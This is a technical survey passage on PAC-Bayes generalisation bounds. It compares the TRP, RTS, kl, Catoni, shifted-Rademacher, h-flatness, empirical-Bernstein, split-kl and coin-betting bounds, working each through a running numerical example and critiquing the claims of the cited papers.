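This bound improves on that of Rivasplata and colleagues by removing the B² under the root, and on that of Tolstikhin and Seldin by replacing 2B with B. It gives 0.0511 in the running example. The formula is symmetric in R̂(Q) and B, and the square root is at most 0.71 times their sum, so the risk is at most 1.71·(R̂(Q) + B).

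### The TRP and RTS bounds

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, propose two more relaxations. The first starts from

kl(q,p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p(1 − q)), for q below p.

In the integral, t is at most p and 1 − t is at most 1 − q, so p(1 − q) is a valid replacement for t(1 − t), and a smaller one than p. Solving for the risk as before gives the TRP (Tighter Refined Pinsker) bound. With B′ = (1 − R̂(Q))·B, it is

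R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B′ + √(2R̂(Q)·B′ + B′²).

This is the formula of Rivasplata and colleagues with B′ in place of B, so it is never looser. The improvement is small at low training errors. In the running example, the bound is 0.0531 instead of 0.0536.

Seldin's textbook contains a stronger inequality with two terms, kl(q,p) ≥ ½(p − q)²·(1/p + 1/(1 − q)). Its right-hand side is 1 + p − q times that of the inequality behind TRP. Finding the bound on p requires solving a cubic equation, and the gain is again small, with a bound of about 0.052.

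The second relaxation, the RTS (Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin) bound, is the same formula as Theorem 9, which García-Pérez and colleagues don't cite. They prove it differently, first showing directly that kl(q,p) ≥ p − √(2pq − q²) by comparing derivatives and then solving for p.

### Training on the kl bound itself

A closed form is convenient for gradient descent but not necessary. García-Pérez and colleagues differentiate the equation that defines the kl bound, generalising a calculation that Germain and colleagues made in 2009. With q = R̂(Q) and p the value of the kl bound, the gradient of p with respect to the parameters of Q is

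ξ·(C × the gradient of R̂(Q) + the gradient of B).

Here C is the difference between the log-odds of p and q, as before, and ξ = 1/((1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p). In the running example, the weights are 1.47 for the empirical risk and 1.65 for B, the same as in Theorem 7 with the best γ and c.

The direction of a gradient step depends on the ratio of B's weight to the empirical risk's weight. This ratio is 1.12 for the kl bound, 1.30 for Theorem 9, 1.60 for the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues, and 3.4 for McAllester's. Training with a looser formula can therefore keep the posterior too close to the prior, even if the kl bound provides the final certificate.

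García-Pérez and colleagues compare three of these objectives on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They choose the priors without using the training images. The next table lists the resulting certificates for the zero–one loss.

| Network and training | Rivasplata's formula | RTS | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 0.425 | 0.335 | 0.356 |
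| MNIST, adjusted for the zero–one loss | 0.345 | 0.329 | 0.325 |
| MNIST, adjusted, with a tuned weight on the KL | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted, 4 layers, 9,946 parameters | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted, 5 layers, 12,266 parameters | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 |

In the first row, the networks are trained to minimise a bound on a rescaled cross-entropy loss, because small changes to the weights usually leave the number of mistakes unchanged, so the zero–one loss gives no gradient. The kl objective gives the lowest bound on the cross-entropy loss (0.165, compared with 0.167 for RTS and 0.171 for Rivasplata's formula) but not on the zero–one loss. For the other rows, García-Pérez and colleagues observe that the two losses stay roughly proportional during training, and rescale the gradient by a running estimate of their ratio. The kl objective then gives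 the smallest average certificate, although its lead over RTS on MNIST is within the variation between random seeds.

They attribute the success of RTS in the first row to its giving the KL too little weight compared with the kl bound. Their numbers don't support this. The network trained on the kl bound has a cross-entropy risk of 0.058 and a KL of 0.052 per example. At those values, the weight on the KL divided by the weight on the risk is about 0.86 for the kl bound, 1.05 for RTS and 1.40 for Rivasplata's formula, so RTS gives the KL more weight than the kl bound does. The third row suggests that this ratio matters more than the choice of formula, since all three objectives reach the same certificate once the weight on the KL is tuned.

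A certificate of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 is a weak guarantee, because random guessing has an error rate of 0.9. García-Pérez and colleagues call their CIFAR-10 bounds the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. That can be true only for priors chosen without data, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds with priors trained on part of the data.

### The formulas on the running example

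The next table gives each bound with its best parameter, except for Catoni's, where the user has fixed C = 1 in advance.

| Bound | Empirical risk 0 | Empirical risk 0.02 | Empirical risk 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni, exponential form, C = 1 | 0.0157 | 0.0468 | 0.300 |
| kl bound and Theorem 7 | 0.0105 | 0.0474 | 0.262 |
| Corollary 8 | 0.0105 | 0.0481 | 0.272 |
| Theorem 9 (RTS) | 0.0105 | 0.0511 | 0.275 |
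| TRP | 0.0211 | 0.0531 | 0.267 |
| Thiemann and Rivasplata | 0.0211 | 0.0536 | 0.276 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.0211 | 0.0616 | 0.286 |
| McAllester | 0.0726 | 0.0926 | 0.273 |

As before, C = 1 suits Catoni's bound only at an empirical risk of 0.02. Which of the parameter-free formulas is smallest also depends on the empirical risk. With B at 0.0105, RTS is the smallest up to an empirical risk of about 0.054, and TRP from there to 0.27. McAllester's bound is the smallest between 0.27 and 0.66, where a coin flip with that probability of heads has a variance close to the maximum of ¼. Above 0.66, TRP is the smallest again. García-Pérez and colleagues map the whole range of R̂(Q) and B and find that McAllester's bound is the smallest over the largest area, though much of that area has higher training errors than a useful classifier would make.

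TRP improves relative to RTS and Corollary 8 as the number of examples grows. When B is small compared with R̂(Q), TRP adds about √(2R̂(Q)(1 − R̂(Q))·B) to the empirical risk, as the kl bound does, while RTS and Corollary 8 add about √(2R̂(Q)·B). With an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL of 97, TRP becomes tighter than RTS at about 100,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, it is already tighter than Corollary 8 for empirical risks above about 0.12, because Corollary 8 ignores the factor 1 − t in the variance.

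## Matching Catoni through shifted Rademacher processes, and a bound based on flatness

Every proof so far bounds the average of an exponential for each predictor and then changes measure from P to Q. Another branch of learning theory treats the predictors as one set and measures how well that set can fit random noise. In *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes*, Jun Yang, Shengyang Sun and Daniel Roy use this approach to recover Catoni's bound with worse constants. They then derive a new bound that replaces the inflated empirical risk with a measure of disagreement between the predictors under Q.

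### Fitting random signs

Give each training example i an independent random sign ε_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Such signs are known as Rademacher variables. For a class F of loss functions f, the Rademacher complexity is

Rad(F) = the average, over samples and signs, of the largest value over f in F of (1/m)·Σ ε_i·f(z_i),

where f(z_i) is the loss on example i. If F contains a single function, the complexity is zero, because the signs average to zero. If F can produce every pattern of zero–one losses, some f errs on exactly the examples with sign +1, and the complexity is ½. The mappings from student IDs to "odd" and "even" in Seldin's example form a class of this second kind.

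Symmetrisation links Rad(F) to generalisation by using a second, imaginary sample of m examples, called the ghost sample. The gap R(f) − R̂(f) is the average difference between the error on the ghost sample and the error on the training sample. Swapping the ith training example with the ith ghost example reverses the sign of the ith difference but leaves the distribution of the two samples unchanged, so the proof can multiply each difference by a random sign. Splitting the result between the two samples then shows that the largest gap is at most 2·Rad(F) on average.

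Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, point out that the average gap of a learning algorithm equals twice the average correlation between its losses and random signs. Rademacher complexity uses the worst correlation in the class instead.

A bound that holds with high probability needs one more step. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the standard choice, McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent examples can stray from its average. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, all f in F satisfy

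R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2·Rad(F) + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

### A posterior as a linear functional

Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (2008), study predictors that take a weighted sum of their inputs. They obtain a PAC-Bayes bound as a by-product, by noticing that a randomised predictor has the same form. Its expected loss on an example z is

the sum, over h, of Q(h) × (loss of h on z).

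The probabilities Q(h) act as the weights, and the losses of all the predictors on z as the inputs. Limiting KL(Q‖P) then restricts the weights, much as limiting their squared length would.

Let F be the set of expected losses of all posteriors with KL(Q‖P) ≤ μ. The duality between KL and the log-Laplace transform, which Catoni's proof also uses, gives for every λ > 0

λ × (largest correlation with the signs) ≤ μ + log E_P[ exp( (λ/m)·Σ ε_i·(loss of h on z_i) ) ].

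For each h, the average of the exponential over the signs is at most e^(λ²/(2m)). Hence Rad(F) ≤ μ/λ + λ/(2m), and setting λ = √(2μm) gives Rad(F) ≤ √(2μ/m). *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) rederives the same bound.

The user doesn't know KL(Q‖P) in advance, so the last step sorts the posteriors into shells with a KL of at most 4, from 4 to 8, from 8 to 16 and so on. Each shell gets half the failure probability of the one before. This technique is called peeling, and it leads to Corollary 8 of Kakade and colleagues: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

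R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + 4.5·√( max(KL(Q‖P), 2)/m ) + √( log(1/δ)/(2m) ).

In the running example with an empirical risk of 0.02, this bound is 0.475, about five times McAllester's 0.093. Kakade and colleagues did little to optimise the constants. Their bound has no log m term, which they present as an improvement on McAllester's original statement for large samples. This is true in the limit, but at δ = 0.05 the factor of 4.5 keeps their bound larger than McAllester's until m exceeds about 10⁹⁵, even for the most favourable KL.

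Two steps in this proof produce the slow rate. The first is McDiarmid's inequality, which uses only the fact that changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/m. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it doesn't take into account the small variance of rare errors, so it adds 0.012 at 10,000 examples however few mistakes the predictors make. The second is the estimate e^(λ²/(2m)), which gives the complexity √(2μ/m). This estimate allows for a predictor that errs on every example, which has the most chances to match the signs by luck. Replacing only one step would leave a term of order 1/√m.

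### Shifting the signs

Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, work with R − (1 + c)·R̂ instead of R − R̂, for some fixed c > 0. They take the idea from Guillaume Lecué and Charles Mitchell, and note that Marten Wegkamp had used a similar one earlier. Writing R̂′ for the error on the ghost sample,

R̂′ − (1 + c)·R̂ = (1 + c/2)·(R̂′ − R̂) − (c/2)·(R̂′ + R̂).

Exchanging the samples reverses the first part and leaves the second unchanged. After symmetrisation, each error therefore contributes ε_i − k instead of ε_i, where

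k = c/(c + 2).

For c = 0.58, which corresponds to Catoni's inflation constant at C = 1, k is about 0.22. The shifted signs are then 0.78 and −1.22, so an extra error lowers the sum on average.

Among N predictors, the best of those that make n errors can by luck reach a sum of about √(2n·log N) with ordinary signs. The shift subtracts kn from this sum, which changes the rate because the difference √(2n·log N) − kn never exceeds (log N)/(2k), however large n is. Lemma 4 of Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke proves this limit. With 1,024 predictors and 10,000 examples, the usual estimate of the complexity is 0.037, while the shifted version with k = 0.22 is at most 0.0016.

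Yang, Sun and Roy apply the idea to posteriors. Their Proposition 3.1 has the same form as Catoni's linear bound. For a fixed c > 0, with high probability, R(Q) ≤ (1 + c)·R̂(Q) + C·(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/m, where the constant C depends on c.

The proof first symmetrises the probability of a large gap instead of the average gap, so it doesn't need McDiarmid's inequality. Suppose some posterior in a shell has R(Q) − (1 + c)·R̂(Q) ≥ t. By Chebyshev's inequality, the ghost sample gives a gap of similar size for the same posterior with probability at least ½. This requires t to be at least a constant divided by m, and the variance of the loss to be at most proportional to its mean, which holds for losses between 0 and 1. The probability of a large gap is then at most four times the probability that the shifted sum is large.

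KL duality handles the shifted sum. For a shell with KL at most μ,

λ × (largest shifted correlation) ≤ μ + log E_P[ exp( (λ/m)·Σ (ε_i − k)·(loss of h on z_i) ) ].

Now average the exponential over the signs. Under the zero–one loss, an example that h classifies correctly contributes a factor of 1, and an example that h gets wrong contributes cosh(λ/m)·e^(−kλ/m). The second factor is at most 1 exactly when

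k ≥ log cosh(λ/m) / (λ/m).

If the condition holds, the whole average is at most 1 for every h, however many errors h makes. Markov's inequality then shows that the shifted correlation exceeds (μ + log(1/δ))/λ with probability at most δ. If λ is proportional to m, this threshold is of order 1/m.

Without a shift, k is 0 and the condition fails for every λ > 0, because its right-hand side is positive. A predictor with n errors then contributes cosh(λ/m)^n, which is about exp(nλ²/(2m²)) for small λ/m. If n is proportional to m, λ can be only of order √m before this factor becomes too large, so the bound has the slow rate again. With a positive k, the proof can hold λ/m fixed, at a value of up to 0.47 when k = 0.22.

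Since k = c/(c + 2), a positive shift requires a positive c, so the bound must multiply the empirical risk by 1 + c. For small c, the largest permitted λ/m is about c, so the complexity term is proportional to 1/(cm). Catoni's bound has the same trade-off between inflating the empirical risk and reducing the complexity term.

One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers wondered whether the technique depends on losses of exactly 0 or 1. This step works for any loss between 0 and 1. A loss of ℓ replaces λ/m with ℓ·λ/m in the condition, and log cosh(x)/x increases with x, so any k large enough for a loss of 1 is also large enough for a smaller loss.

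The shifted Rademacher bound matches Catoni's up to constants but is much looser at realistic sample sizes. With c = 0.58 and a KL of 97, applying Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke's symmetrisation inequality and then the duality step multiplies the complexity term by about 11, compared with 1.58 in Catoni's linear form. In the running example, this gives a bound of about 0.15 before any loss from peeling, or about 0.12 with the best c. McAllester's slow-rate bound gives 0.093 and Catoni's gives 0.047.

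*A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity* (2017), by Peter Grünwald and Nishant Mehta, connects the two theories differently. It defines a single complexity measure and bounds this measure by Rademacher complexity for empirical risk minimisation and by the KL divergence for generalised Bayesian methods. It bounds the excess risk, whereas Proposition 3.1 compares the risk with the training error.

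### What h-flatness measures

The second result of Yang, Sun and Roy replaces the inflation c·R̂(Q) with c times a quantity that can be smaller. Let q_i be the probability that a predictor drawn from Q errs on training example i. For a fixed h between 0 and 1, the h-flatness of Q is

F_h(Q) = (1/m) × the sum, over i, of the average under Q of (loss on z_i − (1 + h)·q_i)².

Here h is a number, not a predictor. For the zero–one loss, expanding the square gives

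F_h(Q) = (1/m) × the sum, over i, of q_i(1 − q_i) + h²·q_i².

The first part, q_i(1 − q_i), measures how much the predictors disagree on example i, and is zero if they are all right or all wrong. The second part counts the errors that remain when they agree, but reduces them by the factor h². The posterior is flat when F_h is small.

If a posterior gives two predictors probability ½ each, and both err on only the first of four training examples, then q_1 = 1 and the other q_i are 0. With h = 0.5, the first example contributes (1 − 1.5)² = 0.25, so the flatness is 0.25/4 = 0.0625.

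Now suppose that one predictor errs on the first example and the other on the second. On each of these examples, q_i is ½ and the squares are (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625, which average 0.3125. The flatness is 2 × 0.3125/4 ≈ 0.156. In both cases, the empirical risk is ¼ and the two predictors have the same training error. So a posterior may not be flat by this definition even if all its predictors have the same training error.

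The next table shows how far the flatness can vary when 10,000 examples give an empirical risk of 0.02, again with h = 0.5.

| How the errors fall | F_h(Q) |
|---|---|
| Every predictor errs on the same 200 examples | 0.0050 |
| Each of 400 examples has q_i = ½ | 0.0125 |
| Every example has q_i = 0.02 | 0.0197 |

These values lie between h²·R̂(Q) and R̂(Q). The flatness also differs from the empirical variance, which compares a predictor's losses across examples.

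In deep learning, flatness usually refers to flat minima, regions of weight space where small changes to the weights barely change the training loss. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber searched for such regions as early as 1994. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), PAC-Bayesian work on the subject typically isolates a term related to the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The h-flatness, by contrast, involves no derivatives and needs only the losses of predictors drawn from Q.

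### Theorem 4.3

Fix c > 0 and h between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. Theorem 4.3 of Yang, Sun and Roy states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + c·F_h(Q) + (4/(Dm))·(3·KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) + K/m.

D is a positive constant that depends on c and h and is always below h²/8. K doesn't depend on Q or m.

The proof again combines symmetrisation, duality and peeling, but the flatness makes the first two harder. Duality applies to averages under Q, which are linear in Q, while the flatness contains the squares q_i². Exchanging examples between the training and ghost samples also changes the flatness, so the proof can no longer split R̂′ − (1 + c)·R̂ into a part that changes sign and a part that stays the same.

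Since F_h(Q) is at most R̂(Q), the empirical part of the new bound is never larger than the (1 + c)·R̂(Q) in Catoni's linear form with the same c. The complexity part, however, is much larger than Catoni's. Because D is below h²/8, the coefficient of the KL, 12/(Dm), is above 96/m for every choice of c and h, compared with 1.58/m in Catoni's linear form with C = 1.

In the running example, the KL term alone is at least 0.93. With an empirical risk of 0.02, the new bound is vacuous when h is below 0.97, and its value is above 0.96 for all other h.

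### How large a sample would show a gain

Yang, Sun and Roy compare their bound with Catoni's at the same inflation, and claim an advantage once m is large enough. The saving on the empirical part is c·(R̂(Q) − F_h(Q)), which doesn't shrink with m, whereas the extra complexity does if the KL stays the same. Writing M for Catoni's multiplier, 1/(1 − e^(−C)), and ignoring K, the new bound is smaller when

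m > [ (12/D − M)·KL(Q‖P) + (4/D − M)·log(1/δ) ] / [ c·(R̂(Q) − F_h(Q)) ].

With C = 1, c = 0.58 and M = 1.58. The KL is still 97 and the empirical risk is still 0.02. In the most favourable case, every predictor under Q makes the same mistakes and D is close to its upper limit. The best h² is then about ½, and the condition requires at least 3.2 million examples. If the errors are spread evenly over all the examples, as in the last row of the table, it requires about 160 million.

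Even this gain depends on leaving Catoni's parameter C at 1. At 3.2 million examples, Catoni's bound with C = 1 and the most favourable version of the flatness bound are both about 0.032. A user who knows the sample will be this large would choose a much smaller C. At C = 0.055, Catoni's bound is 0.0211.

No sample size changes this conclusion. For the zero–one loss, q_i(1 − q_i) + h²·q_i² is at least h²·q_i, so

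c·F_h(Q) ≥ c·h²·R̂(Q).

The empirical part of Theorem 4.3 is therefore at least (1 + ch²)·R̂(Q). Given c and h, one can instead choose the C that makes Catoni's inflation constant equal to 1 + ch². The empirical part of Catoni's bound is then no larger than that of Theorem 4.3, and its complexity part is smaller. With c = 0.58 and h² = ½, this C is about 0.53 and the multiplier of A is 2.4, while Theorem 4.3 multiplies the KL by more than 192/m. Catoni's linear form with this C is smaller than the bound of Theorem 4.3 for every posterior and every m, so the claimed advantage exists only if both bounds must use the same c.

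The theorem gives a saving when the predictors share their mistakes and c is held fixed, but the larger complexity term and the freedom to choose C outweigh it. A version with much better constants could still be useful.

### Trained posteriors, the reviews and a later use

To benefit from a bound that is tighter for flat posteriors, we also need training methods that find them. In preliminary experiments, Yang, Sun and Roy found that posteriors obtained by optimising PAC-Bayes bounds were not flat in their sense. This is plausible because such training favours a low KL and hence a broad posterior, whose predictors tend to err on different examples.

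*Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* presents its flatness result as inspired by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy's 2017 work on PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that this connection still lacked a rigorous basis, but praised the authors for being open about the unsuccessful experiments.

The three reviewers judged the paper favourably overall, but all wanted a fuller comparison with earlier work. One called the comparison with Catoni's bound heuristic, because the paper assumed, without clearly demonstrating it, that the new bound can be stronger in favourable cases. Another pointed out that even when the flatness term is negligible, the rest of the new bound exceeds Catoni's complexity term, whose multiplier can be arbitrarily close to 1. Such a multiplier normally comes with a large inflation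 constant C in Catoni's bound, but the objection holds here because, for a fixed h, negligible flatness implies negligible empirical risk, so a large C adds little to his bound.

The same reviewer asked for a comparison with Tolstikhin and Seldin's variance bound. The authors replied that that bound's variance term could be large in cases where their own term was zero, but the reviewer saw no evidence for this.

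The first reviewer also suggested obtaining the fast rate another way, by combining peeling with Talagrand's inequality, a refinement of McDiarmid's that accounts for the variance of the losses. This combination is the classical way to get fast rates from Rademacher complexity. The area chair repeated the suggestion and asked for better comparisons with earlier bounds, but considered the link between the two theories to be of fundamental interest.

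Wang and Mao later adapted h-flatness to bounds on the average generalisation gap, under the name λ-sharpness. They start with n pairs of examples, and a coin flip decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. Their complexity term is the mutual information between the loss on one member of a pair and the coin flip, which measures how much that loss reveals about whether the example was used for training. For the zero–one loss and suitable constants C₁ and C₂, Theorem 4.5 states that

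average gap ≤ C₁ × sharpness + (1/(C₂n)) × the sum of the n mutual-information terms.

If C₁ and C₂ stay the same, this improves on their bound with an inflated training error by at least C₁·(1 − λ²) times the square of the average training error. At a training error of 0.02, that guaranteed improvement is less than 0.0004·C₁.

Wang and Mao trained a small convolutional network to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart and a larger pretrained network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. On both tasks, the sharpness bound was clearly tighter than an earlier bound based on the binary relative entropy. On synthetic data with ten overlapping classes, that earlier bound was always vacuous, while with more than 50 examples the sharpness bound was competitive with square-root bounds. But they also tested a variance-based bound, and its difference from the sharpness bound was too small to see in their main plots.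 Both bounds limit an average over many possible training sets, and estimating them requires repeated training and held-out examples. So unlike Catoni's bound, neither certifies a particular trained network.

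## Bounds that use the variance, betting or another divergence

Catoni's bound and the kl bound use only the average of the training losses. For the zero–one loss, this loses no information, because a predictor's error rate determines the distribution of its losses, including the variance R(h)(1 − R(h)). For other losses in [0,1], both proofs replace the loss with a random variable that is either 0 or 1 and has the same mean, which gives the largest variance possible for that mean.

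Suppose every predictor under Q has a loss of exactly 0.5 on all 10,000 training examples, with the KL still at 97. The kl bound is 0.572, and Catoni's bound with the best C is 0.570, the same values as if half the losses were 0 and half were 1. But a risk of 0.572 would require at least 14% of new examples to have a loss above 0.5, and none of the 10,000 training examples did. Applying the kl bound to the event "loss above 0.5" limits its probability to 0.0105. Such an example can exceed 0.5 by at most 0.5, so the risk is at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0105, or about 0.505.

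This shortcut requires the user to choose the threshold 0.5 in advance. The bounds below exploit similar structure more generally.

### Estimating the variance

Bernstein's inequality contains the variance of the loss, which is unknown, so a usable bound needs an upper limit on it computed from the data, a point that *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) also makes for dependent examples. For a single fixed predictor with sample variance V̂, Seldin gives Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality:

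R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(2V̂·log(2/δ)/m) + 7·log(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

If the loss is always 0.5, the added amount is 0.0009, compared with 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality.

Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality* (2013), extend this to all posteriors. Let V̂(Q) be the average sample variance of the predictors under Q, and let L = KL(Q‖P) + log(2ν/δ). Here ν is the size of a grid of parameter values, and c > 1 is the ratio between neighbouring values. With c = 1.15, ν is 24 in the running example. Their first theorem limits the average true variance V(Q):

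V(Q) ≤ V̂(Q) + (1 + c)·√(V̂(Q)·L/(2(m − 1))) + 2c·L/(m − 1).

Write V̄ for the right-hand side, or ¼ if that is smaller. Their second theorem then states that

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (1 + c)·√((e − 2)·V̄·L/m),

provided that L is at most (e − 2)·V̄·m. Otherwise the added term is 2L/m. Both theorems hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If V̂(Q) is zero, V̄ is of order L/m, and so is the term added to the empirical risk. The bound therefore has a fast rate whenever the losses vary little, even if they are large.

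The key step in the first theorem is an exponential inequality for the sample variance V̂(h) of a fixed predictor with true variance V(h):

E_S[ exp( λm·(V(h) − V̂(h)) − λ²m²·V(h)/(2(m − 1)) ) ] ≤ 1.

From here, the change of measure works as in Catoni's proof. A union bound over the grid lets λ depend on the data. The second theorem repeats the process for the mean, so the KL term enters the bound twice.

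For the loss that is always 0.5, the bound is 0.529. For the zero–one loss with an empirical risk of 0.02, it is 0.067, compared with 0.047 for Catoni's bound. Tolstikhin and Seldin expect no advantage for zero–one losses. They estimate that their bound can beat the kl bound only if the variance is below about 0.7 times the empirical risk, and the variance almost equals the empirical risk for classifiers with few errors.

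The experiments used linear regression with the absolute error as the loss. On a wine-quality dataset with 6,497 examples and a training loss of 0.106, the bound was 0.162, compared with 0.175 for the kl bound. On a medical dataset with 5,875 examples, it was 0.250, compared with 0.266 for the kl bound. On a concrete-strength dataset with only 1,030 examples, the kl bound was tighter, at 0.242 compared with 0.264, because the other bound's extra 1/m terms were still large.

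### The un-expected Bernstein inequality

A second route avoids estimating the variance separately. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, start from an inequality for a single number x ≤ 1 and a fixed η between 0 and 1. With C = −log(1 − η),

exp(−η·x − (C − η)·x²) ≤ 1 − η·x.

Averaging over x and using 1 − y ≤ e^(−y) gives an exponential inequality in which the square is observed instead of averaged. The name comes from taking x² out of the expectation. If Ŝ(Q) denotes the average squared training loss, the change of measure then yields, for all Q,

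R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [(C − η)/η]·Ŝ(Q) + A/η.

For the zero–one loss, Ŝ(Q) equals R̂(Q) and η is 1 − e^(−C), so the bound reduces to the linear form of Catoni's bound. For other losses in [0,1], the bound is at least as tight as the linear form with the same C, because squaring such a loss cannot increase it.

The square is not centred, however. A loss that is always 0.5 has an average square of 0.25, and the bound with the best η is 0.578, slightly worse than the kl bound. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of a reference predictor first. They split the sample into halves, train a reference and a prior on each half, and evaluate them on the other. Write V for the average squared difference between the losses of predictors from Q and those of the references, and V′ for the references' average squared loss on the examples they did not see. With c_η = (−log(1 − η) − η)/η, the result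 is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [ c_η·V + (KL₁ + KL₂ + 2·log(k/δ))/(ηm) ] + [ c_ν·V′ + log(k/δ)/(νm) ].

KL₁ and KL₂ are the divergences of Q from the two priors. The user may pick η and ν from a grid of k values after seeing the data. The last bracket is usually of order 1/√m, but it contains no KL term, so a complicated model doesn't enlarge it.

For the zero–one loss, V is the frequency with which exactly one of the two predictors errs. If the empirical risk is 0.2, the references have the same error rate, V = 0.01 and the total KL is 97, then at 10,000 examples the two brackets are 0.025 and 0.014, and the bound is 0.239. The kl bound with the same two priors gives 0.263. At an empirical risk of 0.02 with V = 0.002, this bound gives 0.047 and the kl bound gives 0.048. This bound can therefore improve on Catoni's for zero–one losses only when the error rate is substantial and the learning algorithm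 is stable enough that training on half the data produces nearly the same mistakes.

Mhammedi and colleagues also prove that, under the Bernstein condition, the first bracket shrinks faster than 1/√m if the excess risks of Q and the references also shrink faster than 1/√m. The part of the bound that contains the KL can then have a fast rate even when noisy labels keep the empirical risk positive.

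In their logistic regression experiments, the baselines included Catoni's bound with its geometric grid, which was worse than both bounds shown here on every real dataset.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error | Un-expected Bernstein | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 0.272 | 0.521 | 0.411 |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 2,556 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.165 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
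| Adult | 24,130 | 0.168 | 0.195 | 0.234 |

These results reflect the priors as well as the bounds, because only the new bound used priors trained on half the data. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, repeated the linear-classifier experiment with trained priors for both bounds, and the two were about equal. They attribute this to good priors making the KL small, which leaves little for a faster rate to improve. Much of the advantage in the table therefore probably comes from the priors.

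### Splitting a loss into coin flips

The difference between two zero–one losses takes the values −1, 0 and 1. The kl bound suits coin flips, and Bernstein bounds suit losses that are nearly always 0. Wu and Seldin wanted one inequality that does well in both situations. For a loss between a and b, they choose a value μ in advance and write

loss = μ + (amount above μ) − (amount below μ).

They then rescale each part to [0,1] and apply the kl bound to it, using the upper inverse for the amount above μ and the lower inverse for the amount below. The proof is a union bound over the two applications, which changes log(2√m/δ) to log(4√m/δ). If the loss has three possible values and μ is the middle one, each part takes only two values, the case in which the kl bound is nearly exact.

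With the zero–one loss, the method reduces to the kl bound with a slightly larger logarithm, so it does not improve on Catoni's bound. If the loss is always 0.5 and μ = 0.5, both parts are zero and the bound is 0.505.

In simulations with a single predictor and 100 examples, the split-kl inequality was close to the tightest competitor across the range of three-valued distributions, and sometimes tighter than all of them. The empirical Bernstein inequality was usually the loosest. The differences were smaller for trained posteriors. In experiments on weighted majority votes, the split-kl and un-expected Bernstein bounds were tighter than a bound based on estimated variances, but only about as tight as bounds that used the ordinary kl inequality, and the kl bound was sometimes the tightest.

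### A gambler's wealth in place of the exponential

Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, derive a bound that adapts to the losses without a reference predictor or a chosen middle value. Fix a predictor h and imagine a gambler with an initial wealth of 1. Before each example, the gambler bets on whether the loss of h will be above or below R(h). A bet of size λ multiplies the wealth by

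1 + λ·(loss − R(h)).

A negative λ is a bet on a low loss. Keeping λ between −1/(1 − R(h)) and 1/R(h) prevents the wealth from becoming negative. The expected loss is R(h), so the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1 under any strategy. The proof needs only the existence of a good strategy, so nobody has to play the game or know R(h).

Catoni's proof fits this description. For the zero–one loss, the exponential e^(U(h)) in that proof equals the wealth of a gambler who always bets λ = −η/(1 − η·R(h)), with η = 1 − e^(−C). For fractional losses, the wealth is larger than the exponential, because it is linear in the loss. Using the wealth instead, with C still fixed in advance, gives

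R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−G − A)]/η,

where G is the average of −log(1 − η·loss) over Q and the training examples. For zero–one losses G is C·R̂(Q), which recovers the exponential form of Catoni's bound. For all other losses in [0,1], G is smaller.

Jang and colleagues go further and let the bet depend on the data. Let W*(h) be the final wealth under the best constant λ in hindsight. Their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

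E_Q[log W*(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + log( √π·Γ(m + 1)/Γ(m + ½) ).

Γ is the gamma function, and the last term is about log(1.77√m), or 5.2 at 10,000 examples. This term is needed because W*(h) is computed in hindsight. A known betting algorithm that uses only past losses always ends with at least W*(h) divided by the quantity inside the logarithm. The proof averages that algorithm's wealth over the prior, applies the usual change of measure, and replaces Markov's inequality with Ville's, which extends it to fair games.

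For zero–one losses, log W*(h) equals m·kl(R̂(h), R(h)), and Jensen's inequality then gives the kl bound with a slightly smaller logarithmic term. Weaker lower bounds on log W*(h) give McAllester's bound and an empirical Bernstein bound, up to constants. All of these bounds hold on the same event, so the user can take the smallest without dividing δ among them. Catoni's bound with a C chosen in advance does not follow in this way, because it has no logarithmic term.

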